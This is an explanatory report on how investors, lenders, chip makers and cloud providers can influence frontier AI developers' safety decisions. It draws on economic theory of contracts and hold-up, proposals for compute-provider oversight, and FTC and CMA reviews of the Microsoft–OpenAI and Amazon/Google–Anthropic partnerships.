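# Investors and computing suppliers as a hidden influence on frontier AI developers

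## Who pays for frontier AI developers and who supplies their computing power

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and the AI division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company (Grok). All of them need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Some cannot pay for it out of their own sales, so they rely on backers: investors, lenders, chip makers such as Nvidia, and cloud providers, which rent out computing in their data centres. The largest cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

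These backers have their own interests, and several sell AI models that compete with the ones they help fund. Developers make decisions that affect people outside the company, such as how long to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If a backer can sway such a decision, the public has a reason to know who the backer is and what it can demand, but much of that information is private.

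### Why developers need outside money and compute

Developers spend heavily on compute because they expect more of it to produce better models. SpaceX told prospective shareholders in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that for complex work compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". SpaceX has an obvious reason to write that, since it is selling shares in a data-centre business, but its rivals spend as if they agree. When OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, it listed its needs in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) as "compute, distribution, and capital". Cloud providers help with distribution as well as compute, by reselling developers' models to their own clients and keeping a fee.

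The money problem arises largely because a developer has to reserve computing capacity well before it knows how many customers it will have. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic spent roughly two dollars on computing and related infrastructure for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025. A year later those costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved. For a long period, though, someone other than customers had to cover the difference.

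AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing across the industry. The $1.57 trillion total overstates what the buyers must pay, because it counts contracts at face value and includes optional maximums.

Google DeepMind and Meta don't have to go to a separate investor for their next round of funding. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta runs its AI work in-house, so both draw on the profits of large advertising businesses. Meta does still buy computing from outside suppliers ($65.2 billion of contracts on the same tracker). Commercial pressure on the two developers' safety decisions would come mostly from their own management, and no investment contract would record it.

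### The forms the money takes

The legal form of a deal determines much of what a backer can do afterwards. Lawyers and economists distinguish cash-flow rights, which are claims on a company's profits or value, from control rights, which are legal powers over its decisions, such as votes, board seats and vetoes.

Ordinary shares, or equity, usually carry both. Microsoft, the standard example, held 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, Fortune reported. (OpenAI has since sold new shares to others, which will have reduced that percentage unless Microsoft bought more.) But a nonprofit foundation kept control of OpenAI, so even a very large shareholder can lack the final say.

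Amazon and Google together own a little over a quarter of Anthropic. Their shares, called Class N, give them an economic claim on the company but no vote. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N as identical to the company's ordinary Class A shares except for voting and conversion, and its holders as mainly "strategic business partners". Class N shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer.

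Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later swap for shares. It can convert the notes only while its stake stays under an agreed ceiling. Until it converts them, Amazon is a creditor, so counting only its shares understates its investment.

In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Of that, $10 billion was committed at once and the other $30 billion is milestone funding, which Google pays only if Anthropic meets set targets.

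Under a fixed compute commitment, a developer promises to pay a supplier for a set amount of computing whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has made such commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth at least $276 billion according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a delay in opening a data centre also delays payment.

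One backer can combine several of these forms. The chipmaker Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it each quarter, and that the rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom also bought Anthropic shares when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026.

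### Who backs whom

Three of the five developers depend on outsiders for money, compute or both. Their main backers in late 2026 were as follows.

| Developer | Who holds control | Main investors and lenders | Cloud providers | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; a separate trust elects most directors | Amazon and Google (non-voting); Microsoft and Nvidia; AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which bought in at the listing; venture firms including Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed; state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi | Amazon (the main one), Google, Microsoft, SpaceX; smaller suppliers such as Akamai and Nscale | Google with Broadcom; Amazon; makers of graphics processors (GPUs), through SpaceX |
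| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, Amazon, SoftBank, Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon | Nvidia |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | Stock-market shareholders; early investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund, Sequoia and Valor; banks including Goldman Sachs | Mostly its own data centres | Nvidia; also a chip-making project of its own, Terafab |

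The Anthropic row draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*; Nolan; and a company announcement posted on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an Anthropic investor. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* is the source for SpaceX's early investors, and it also gives Musk's share of the votes before the listing as 85.1%.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a developer that falls out with one of them cannot simply turn to a rival's backer. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

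SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is on paper the least exposed of the three to its backers' wishes, because it builds its own data centres and outside shareholders cannot outvote its founder. It still borrows from banks, though, and one of its investors, Valor's founder Antonio Gracias, sits on its board. SpaceX also supplies computing power to its competitors. Anthropic rents capacity in Colossus, the SpaceX data centres that train Grok, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, names computing leases as one reason SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion.

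Some suppliers depend on backers of their own. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to provide computing for OpenAI, and had to raise money to build the capacity. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had the funding it needed, part of it from its own vendors, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Those vendors and lenders have a stake in OpenAI's success, though they don't appear on any list of its investors.

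### Safety decisions a backer might care about

A safety decision is a choice about testing, delaying, restricting, securing or withdrawing a model, or about who oversees those choices. Six of them touch a backer's interests directly:

- The release date. A later launch means later revenue, for the developer and for any cloud provider that resells the model.
- The length of testing before release, which often sets the release date.
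- Limits on use, meaning which customers may have the model and for what. A cloud provider with military or security clients may want fewer limits.
- Spending on security, chiefly to stop thieves from copying a model. It costs money and computing, and brings in no sales.
- The make-up of the oversight body. At Anthropic this is a board whose majority a trust of financially disinterested people elects; at OpenAI the nonprofit foundation has control.
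- Positions on regulation. Large technology companies lobby on AI law themselves and may not like what a company they fund tells legislators.

Backers sometimes want a developer to be more cautious. A cloud provider that sells a model on its own platform shares the embarrassment, and perhaps the lawsuits, when the model does harm, and a long-term shareholder may prefer a slow launch to a scandal. Influence over safety decisions is worth knowing about whether it makes developers more or less cautious.

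Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This gives directors a legal reason to refuse a profitable request, but does not require them to refuse or to disclose the request.

### What outsiders cannot see

Three separate things can be hidden, and a rule that reveals one of them may do nothing for the others.

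It can be hard to tell who a developer's investors are. An investor can hold its stake through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold a single investment. The share register then shows the vehicle's name instead of the beneficial owner's, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the stake. Suppliers can be hard to identify too, even in public documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US securities regulator that year. Both sides named each other in only four of the eighteen ties between them. Alphabet referred to Anthropic as "a private company", and SpaceX's quarterly report listed it as "Customer B". The content delivery firm Akamai named Anthropic in its filings, but Anthropic did not name Akamai in its prospectus, although it had committed about $11.6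 billion to the firm.

The newsletter also found that every supplier for which the Anthropic contract was worth 39% or more of yearly revenue named Anthropic somewhere. Alphabet, at about 4%, and Microsoft, at about 2%, did not. Amazon was the exception, naming Anthropic even though the contract was worth only 1.5% of its yearly revenue. Seven companies is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because companies disclose what matters to their own shareholders, and a deal that is enormous for a developer can be minor for a much larger supplier.

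The second hidden thing is the terms of these deals. Until Anthropic prepared to list, outsiders knew the size of Google's stake only from court documents, and Amazon did not disclose its percentage. The listing revealed more, but Rijo found that large parts of the contracts Anthropic published were blacked out, including the revenue targets behind Google's funding. US rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers not material. OpenAI has no public filing, and AIStockWire notes that most of its computing contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot work out what it would cost OpenAI to cancel them.

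The third is whether a backer has used its terms. A contract may give a company the right to be consulted, but phone calls and remarks at quarterly meetings are not reported in a prospectus. In 2024 the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used its power to compel answers from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked, among other things, how the partnerships affected decisions about new product releases, what oversight rights the investors had, and what the parties discussed at their regular meetings.

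### Three claims about leverage

People who argue about backers' influence often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a backer has formal leverage, such as a vote, a veto, a payment it can withhold, or computing capacity it can refuse to renew. The second is that the backer has used this leverage. The third is that having or using it changed a decision.

Suppose a developer will receive $5 billion from an investor if its revenue reaches a target by the end of December. In October, its safety team asks for six more weeks to test a new model, which would push the launch into January. The contract gives the investor leverage, even if the investor has never heard of the model. The investor uses that leverage if one of its executives calls the developer and refuses to move the deadline. Suppose the developer then cuts the testing short and launches in November.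 The investor changed the decision only if the developer would otherwise have waited. The developer might have launched in November anyway, for example because a competitor had just released something better.

The call may never happen. The developer's finance chief can also read the clause, and may argue for the November launch without anyone outside asking. In that case the investor's leverage has changed a decision without the investor using it, and a regulator would find no letter or meeting note from the investor.

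A contract that outsiders can read is good evidence that a backer has leverage on paper. The stakes, notes and commitments in the table above show only that kind of leverage. Showing that a backer used its position requires correspondence, board minutes or sworn testimony. It is hardest to show that the backer changed a decision, because that also requires some way of judging what the developer would have done without the backer.

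## How money and computing supply can turn into influence: the theory

A payment clause can lead a finance chief to argue for an early launch without any prompting from the investor. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how contracts produce this kind of behaviour. Much of their work starts from the fact that nobody can foresee everything that will happen during a long deal. A cloud contract from 2021, for example, is unlikely to cover the possibility that the customer builds a model that is good at breaking into computers. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and they study who gets to decide in the cases a contract doesn't cover.

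### Who decides when the contract is silent

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define a residual right of control as the right to decide everything about an asset that its owner has not signed away. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a set number of copies, then wants a second run that the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. When a developer rents computing, the cloud provider keeps the residual rights of control.

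That may be less bad for the developer than it sounds. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the same facts and can renegotiate at no cost. The second run then goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs, whoever owns the press, and ownership affects only how much the publisher pays for that run. (Their main subject is how ownership affects what each side invests beforehand.) Under the same assumptions, a cloud provider's rights would cost a developer money without changing when it releases a model.

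The argument fails if one side has nothing to bargain with. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, studied an entrepreneur with no wealth and a rich investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about what economists call private benefits, such as satisfaction in the work, a better reputation or the chance to hire relatives.

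*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives a simplified numerical example. The entrepreneur has a 10% share of the project's cash and the investor has 90%. Continuing the project gives the entrepreneur $100 in private benefits but loses $80 in cash, so the two are better off overall if it continues. An investor with control will still close it, because she would bear $72 of the loss. The entrepreneur would pay her up to $92 to keep it open but doesn't have the cash. If the loss is $200 instead, the two are better off overall if the project closes, but an entrepreneur with control will continue because his $100 benefit exceeds his $20 share of the loss.

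Aghion and Bolton propose that control should depend on events. The investor should have control in situations where money matters most, and the entrepreneur in situations where private benefits matter most. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, because the owners run the company while it pays its debts and the creditors take over if it defaults. Venture capital contracts divide control more finely. Hart reports that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 venture investments in 119 companies and found that voting rights, board seats and future funding often depended on measured performance. For example, an investor might gain control of the board if earnings fell below a set level.

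In this framework, a developer's wish to test a model for longer is a private benefit, at least where the investor gains nothing from the testing. The theory then implies that safety decisions are most vulnerable to investor pressure when a developer is short of cash. A rich developer can pay for the delay it wants, but one that has just missed a target may have lost the right to choose. "Better off together" covers only the developer and the investor, so the calculation leaves out any harm the model does to other people.

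The 1992 model has critics, including Bolton, one of its creators. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (2014), he recalls that in the first version the two sides disagreed about how likely the project was to succeed, and that colleagues almost unanimously advised dropping this assumption. The discarded version may suit AI better, since a safety team and an investor can both want to avoid harm and still disagree about how likely it is. Vauhkonen (2002) showed in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that the main result holds only under an additional condition. Goldstein observes in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture notes, that control in the model shifts whenever things go badly, while a lender usually has to wait for a default to take control.

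Heavy debt can affect risk-taking well before any default. Hart describes a 1976 argument by Michael Jensen and William Meckling that the owners of a deeply indebted company have reason to gamble, because they keep the gains if the gamble succeeds, while their creditors bear much of the loss if it fails. Large fixed compute commitments could have a similar effect. A developer that must earn enough to cover them may risk a rushed launch that its suppliers would prefer it to avoid.

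### What a revenue target does to a delay

Suppose an investor promises a developer $30 billion if its revenue reaches a target by a certain date. (Google's milestone funding for Anthropic is the same size, but the probabilities here are invented.) If the developer launches its new model on schedule, it has an 80% chance of meeting the target. Six more weeks of testing would cut the chance to 60%, and expected funding would fall from $24 billion to $18 billion. The extra testing therefore costs the developer $1 billion a week in expected funding, even though the investor has not asked it to launch sooner.

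The $6 billion overstates the damage in one respect. The developer gives up shares in exchange for the money, so it loses access to funding, which it may be able to replace. The full $6 billion is at stake only if nobody else will invest. If the developer could raise the same $30 billion elsewhere on terms that were $3 billion worse, the delay would cost it 20% of $3 billion, or $600 million.

The pressure also depends on how close the target is. If the delay cut the chance of meeting it from 98% to 97%, expected funding would fall by $300 million. If the target were out of reach, the delay would not reduce expected funding. An investor could remove most of the pressure by paying in proportion to revenue, or by moving the deadline when the developer postpones a launch for safety reasons.

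The target affects daily work too. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the idea feared that teachers would drill what the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort *t* among several tasks and receives a fixed sum β plus a rate α on a measured result. With a single measure, the job is worth this much to the worker:

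β + αμ(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

Here μ(t) is the expected result and C(t) is the worker's personal cost of effort. The last term is the cost of risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measurement (σ²). Effort that does not affect the measured result appears only in C(t).

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when good measures of output exist. Revenue is easier to measure than the thoroughness of a test for dangerous abilities. By this reasoning, an investor who valued both would avoid strong rewards for hitting a revenue target or would protect the testing in some other way.

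They discuss two such protections. An employer can restrict the competing activity, which for a developer might mean a rule that no model ships before its tests are complete. Or it can split the work, so that the safety staff's pay does not depend on sales. Splitting the work gives only partial protection, because a chief executive still has to choose between the two teams' advice while facing the revenue target. The result also depends on the tasks competing for attention, and if customers pay more for safer models, a revenue target rewards some of the safety work.

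### Relying on one supplier

A developer can be vulnerable to a supplier that owns none of its shares. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that its owner installs for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can plead hard times and cut the fee to just above $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept than to walk away. The publisher can therefore extract nearly $2,000 a day by going back on the deal.

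Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson had already described the underlying problem in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), which is that a company may have many possible partners before it signs a contract but very few afterwards. The press owner can exploit the publisher in the same way. A newspaper that has to print tonight cannot wait for a court, so a threat to remove the press works even though carrying it out would breach the contract.

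A developer that has adapted its software to one supplier's chips would find it hard to switch, so the supplier can demand concessions. It would probably ask for money first. If it can raise its price by $100 million, it has little reason to ask for a looser safety policy instead, unless it profits directly from the model's launch, as a cloud provider that resells the model does.

Long contracts and the prospect of losing future business both restrain hold-up, but a contract that protects one side can expose the other. Klein and colleagues describe how General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%, so that Fisher could safely invest in the machinery. Demand then soared, General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next door to the car factories. General Motors had also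 bought 60% of Fisher's shares, but the Fisher brothers seem to have kept complete control until it bought the rest in 1926. Ronald Coase, whose work Klein and colleagues were building on, later disputed the hold-up part of this story. Fixed compute commitments are similarly lopsided, because they make it safe for a supplier to build a data centre but expensive for the developer to postpone the model that would have filled it.

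Sociologists have a broader account, which applies even if neither side has sunk money into the relationship. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argue that outsiders gain control over an organisation by controlling resources it needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the chapter that sets out the theory, dependence grows with the importance of the resource, with the holder's discretion over who gets it, and with how few others control it. Compute is important to a developer, and few companies can supply it at the scale needed. The holder's discretion varies, since a signed contract removes much of it until renewal. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI and concludes that whoever controls scarce inputs can set prices and indirectly control risks further down the chain. It also concedes that researchers know little about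 how compute and capital flow between particular companies.

### Why a backer might have little power, or want more caution

A supplier that builds data centres or designs chips around one developer also comes to depend on that developer. The developer may be its largest chip customer, and losing that order could leave expensive equipment idle and discourage other buyers. Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of filings showed that some of Anthropic's suppliers get more than a third of their revenue from Anthropic. Carrying out a threat to withhold capacity would seriously hurt these suppliers' own business. This dependence is weaker when compute is scarce, because the supplier can then rent the same machines to another customer within weeks.

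Having several suppliers also helps, but only if they can replace one another. In the printing example, if the second publisher had been willing to pay $5,000, the first could have extracted only $500. Goldstein summarises a 1996 model by Bolton and David Scharfstein in which a manager borrows from two creditors, each with a claim on a different asset. The assets are worth more together than apart, so the manager has to satisfy both creditors to keep the business whole, and ends up with less than if there had been one. A developer that could move its work from Amazon to Google would gain from having both. If it needed Amazon for training and Google for serving customers, either could halt its business.

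The strongest reply is that a backer may want the developer to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several firms, which build products on it. Only those firms lose reputation or face regulatory penalties when something goes wrong. The model's maker first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then choose their own safety spending before they compete for customers. Since the maker doesn't bear the losses from accidents, its reward for a safer model has to come from the firms that use it. A cloud provider that resells a developer's model is in much the same position as those firms, so it has reason to demand safety work and to pay for some of it.

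This reasoning applies to harms that also hurt the backer. The paper's accidents are things like toxic output and unqualified advice. In a catastrophe, a backer can lose no more than its own value, however many other people suffer, so it will probably be less cautious than the public would want. But a very large company has far more to lose than its investment in the developer, which may make Google or Amazon more cautious than a venture fund with the same stake.

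None of these theories shows how large the effect is. Grossman and Hart concede that parts of their theory lack "quantitative completeness", and Bolton calls the 1992 model too abstract to be operationally useful. The $6 billion in the example follows entirely from two invented percentages. To replace them, a researcher would need the developer's private forecasts with and without the delay, the terms on which it could have raised the money elsewhere, and some idea of how much its managers valued the extra testing. Economists have measured the effects of lenders' control in other industries, where the data are better.

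### Cloud providers as overseers

Some researchers would like cloud providers to have more power over developers, so long as they use it on the public's behalf. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that regulators depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves. They propose legal duties for compute providers similar to those of banks, which must verify customers and stop illicit payments, and airlines, which must keep passenger records and deny boarding to some passengers. Compute providers would have to help protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

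The proposal is practical partly because only a few customers run jobs large enough to matter. Providers also already hold billing records and basic technical data. Heim and colleagues think providers could use these to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the job has used, without reading the customer's code. The United States took a first step in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report when they trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

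The main weakness for safety decisions is that a provider cannot tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test unless it has access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, will eventually solve this. Each provider also sees only its own data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several providers or countries. It adds that nobody has systematically tested the methods for recognising AI training against customers who try to disguise it.

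Privacy is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring what customers do in the cloud would be legal or commercially viable at the scale required. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that providers checking how people use finished models would face huge numbers of small automated requests instead of a few long jobs. It also cites the argument that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave cloud providers with less to control.

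A provider that owns part of a developer has a conflict of interest when it inspects that developer. Amazon and Google would sometimes have to stop an Anthropic launch from which they expected to profit. Both also compete with Anthropic, so either could cite safety as a reason to slow it down. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that close ties between providers and developers complicate oversight. They propose regulating the providers themselves and applying the same rules to companies that use their own data centres, which would include Google and SpaceX.

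## What competition authorities found when they read the agreements

Two regulators, the FTC in the United States and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the UK, have had the legal power to read the contracts between cloud providers and the developers they fund. Each examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. They were looking for threats to competition and did not set out to learn about safety.

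### What the FTC asked for

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allowed the agency to issue its 2024 orders without accusing the five companies of anything. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

Besides product releases and oversight rights, the orders covered decisions to start or drop a product, set its price, give customers access to it, and hire or assign staff. Several of these overlap with safety decisions. The orders would probably have covered a letter in which an investor objected to a delayed launch. But they did not mention safety, and staff analysed the answers for competition issues, so the lack of such a letter in their findings is only weak evidence that none exists.

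Staff also had to protect trade secrets. They blacked out many passages and attributed most terms to "at least one" partnership without naming it. A reader can learn that a clause exists somewhere among the three deals, but often not which company benefits from it. (Anthropic's 2026 filings have since disclosed some of its terms.)

### Rights over a developer's decisions

In at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives can consult with or advise the developer. One partnership gives the provider input on a subject that staff blacked out, and at least one entitles it to advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the provider time to object. Staff wrote that the providers had used these rights to differing extents, but gave no examples.

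Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. When Microsoft gave up the observer seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that regular stakeholder meetings would help the companies work together on "safety and security". The published findings don't describe what happened at those meetings.

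Parity may be the part of these agreements most relevant to safety. It means that the provider's customers get the same models as the developer's own customers, at the same time and on similar terms. One provider called simultaneous release its "core ask". In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers.

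Staff discussed parity clauses as a commercial restriction, but they could also complicate a cautious launch. A developer might want to offer a new model only on its own service for the first month, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly if necessary. Under a strict parity clause, it would have to launch on its partner's service at the same time unless the partner agreed to wait.

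### Money that returns as cloud spending

By January 2025, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had committed to spend unspecified billions with Microsoft. Staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it may reduce how much an investor could lose.

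FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one provider had said publicly that it made its investment decision separately from its cloud contract. One provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. Such a link could give providers leverage, because a developer that wants to renegotiate its computing contract may also have to think about its next round of funding.

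Another internal document is relevant to whether suppliers depend on developers as much as developers depend on them. In it, one provider wrote that if its partner defaulted, which it thought improbable, it could sell the computing capacity to others or use it itself. However, it wrote this during a severe shortage of AI chips.

Staff also confirmed that several partnerships share revenue. According to press reports they cite, providers also get a share of the sales a developer makes through its own service. A provider with this right earns money from a launch even if customers never use its cloud, so it has another reason to care about the launch date.

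### Engineers, data and the cost of leaving

At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, sometimes for most of their time. One of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Several partnerships gave the provider access to the developer's models, training methods or other core technology, and one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

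Providers received business information too. One saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting AI companies' computing needs.

A provider with engineers on site and weekly sales figures would probably hear early about a troubled launch, and it might notice a safety problem that the developer had missed. Knowing about a developer's plans is different from influencing them, however. In a summary of the study, FTC staff listed as an open question how providers share what they learn among their investment, cloud and AI development teams.

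Besides the cost of adapting software to another supplier's chips, staff said that spending commitments and exclusivity terms in some contracts make switching harder, as does Amazon and Google offering their own AI chips only through their clouds. As an example of a slow move, staff cited OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud and seems to have still been moving in December 2020. The evidence for the second date is weak, consisting of a change to OpenAI's public code with the note "move to azure". Staff did not estimate what a switch would cost today.

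In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, Holyoak supported publishing the study and wrote that it gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than was previously available. She dissented from section 5, in which staff suggested that the deals could raise switching costs, limit other developers' access to computing and talent, and give providers sensitive information. Staff had described these effects as "areas to watch" and left a full analysis to others. Holyoak's short statement gives no argument against section 5 and refers readers to Ferguson's own statement for his concerns.

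Holyoak also suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies might impose design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. Her concern was censorship, but a contract that can set what a chatbot refuses to discuss could also set other limits on its use. Her question comes closer to safety decisions than anything in the FTC's orders.

### Britain's test of material influence

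The CMA was deciding whether it could review the partnerships as mergers. The Enterprise Act 2002 allows this only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. In addition, either the target must have had UK sales above a threshold (£70 million in the Anthropic cases), or the two companies together must supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. For a completed deal, the CMA generally has four months to act after the deal closes or the important facts become known.

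Control has three levels in this law. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy significantly. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial goals.

The CMA's 2024 decision on Google, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, explains how the CMA looks for material influence. The CMA considers votes and board seats, but also supply contracts, an investor's standing in the industry, and financial dependence, such as a lender's ability to threaten to withdraw a loan. It may also ask whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with its investor. This covers a finance chief who argues for an early launch to avoid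 such a conflict, even if no investor has raised the issue. The test is whether an investor is able to influence the company, so the CMA can find material influence without proving that anyone used it.

| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
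| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Without material influence, there was no merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft's influence had not grown into de facto control |

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA recorded that Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues" and raise concerns about them. The published version redacts the list of what those issues include. The CMA thought such rights could in principle contribute to material influence, but it never decided whether they did, because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. A backer can therefore gain influence over a young developer before the developer is large enough for merger law to apply.

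The CMA did reach a finding on Google's influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and several other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic bought computing from both Amazon and Google and sold its models through several channels. The CMA read a large number of internal documents and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy. Most of the contact between the two companies was technical.

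This is the best outside evidence that a backer was not using its position, at least up to 2024. However, one step in the CMA's reasoning applies poorly to safety. The CMA gave weight to the possibility that Anthropic's other investors might not want what Google wanted. They may well disagree about which cloud Anthropic should favour, but Amazon and Google both resell Anthropic's models, so they could easily agree on whether a new model should launch this month or next.

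The case also shows how long such rights can go unnoticed. Google obtained its consultation rights in a side letter, a separate agreement that supplements the main contract. The first version dates from October 2022. The CMA learned of the rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA explained why it could no longer act on that influence. It had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and the deadline for reviewing it had passed by the time OpenAI became important. The CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

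The CMA began its inquiry in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. It then announced that it was hiring Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had only indirect contact, through Altman, about who should join the new board, and its role in choosing the members was not decisive.

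The dispute was over who would run and oversee OpenAI, so the CMA's account is evidence that a backer used its position in something close to a safety decision. The account also somewhat supports the claim that the backer changed the result, though the CMA said only that it may have.

The evidence on commercial decisions is stronger. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing to exert a high degree of influence, but it deleted most of the examples from the published text. The remaining text shows that something Microsoft did affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI also approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The deletions hide whether Microsoft objected. OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, which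 Microsoft seems to have accepted.

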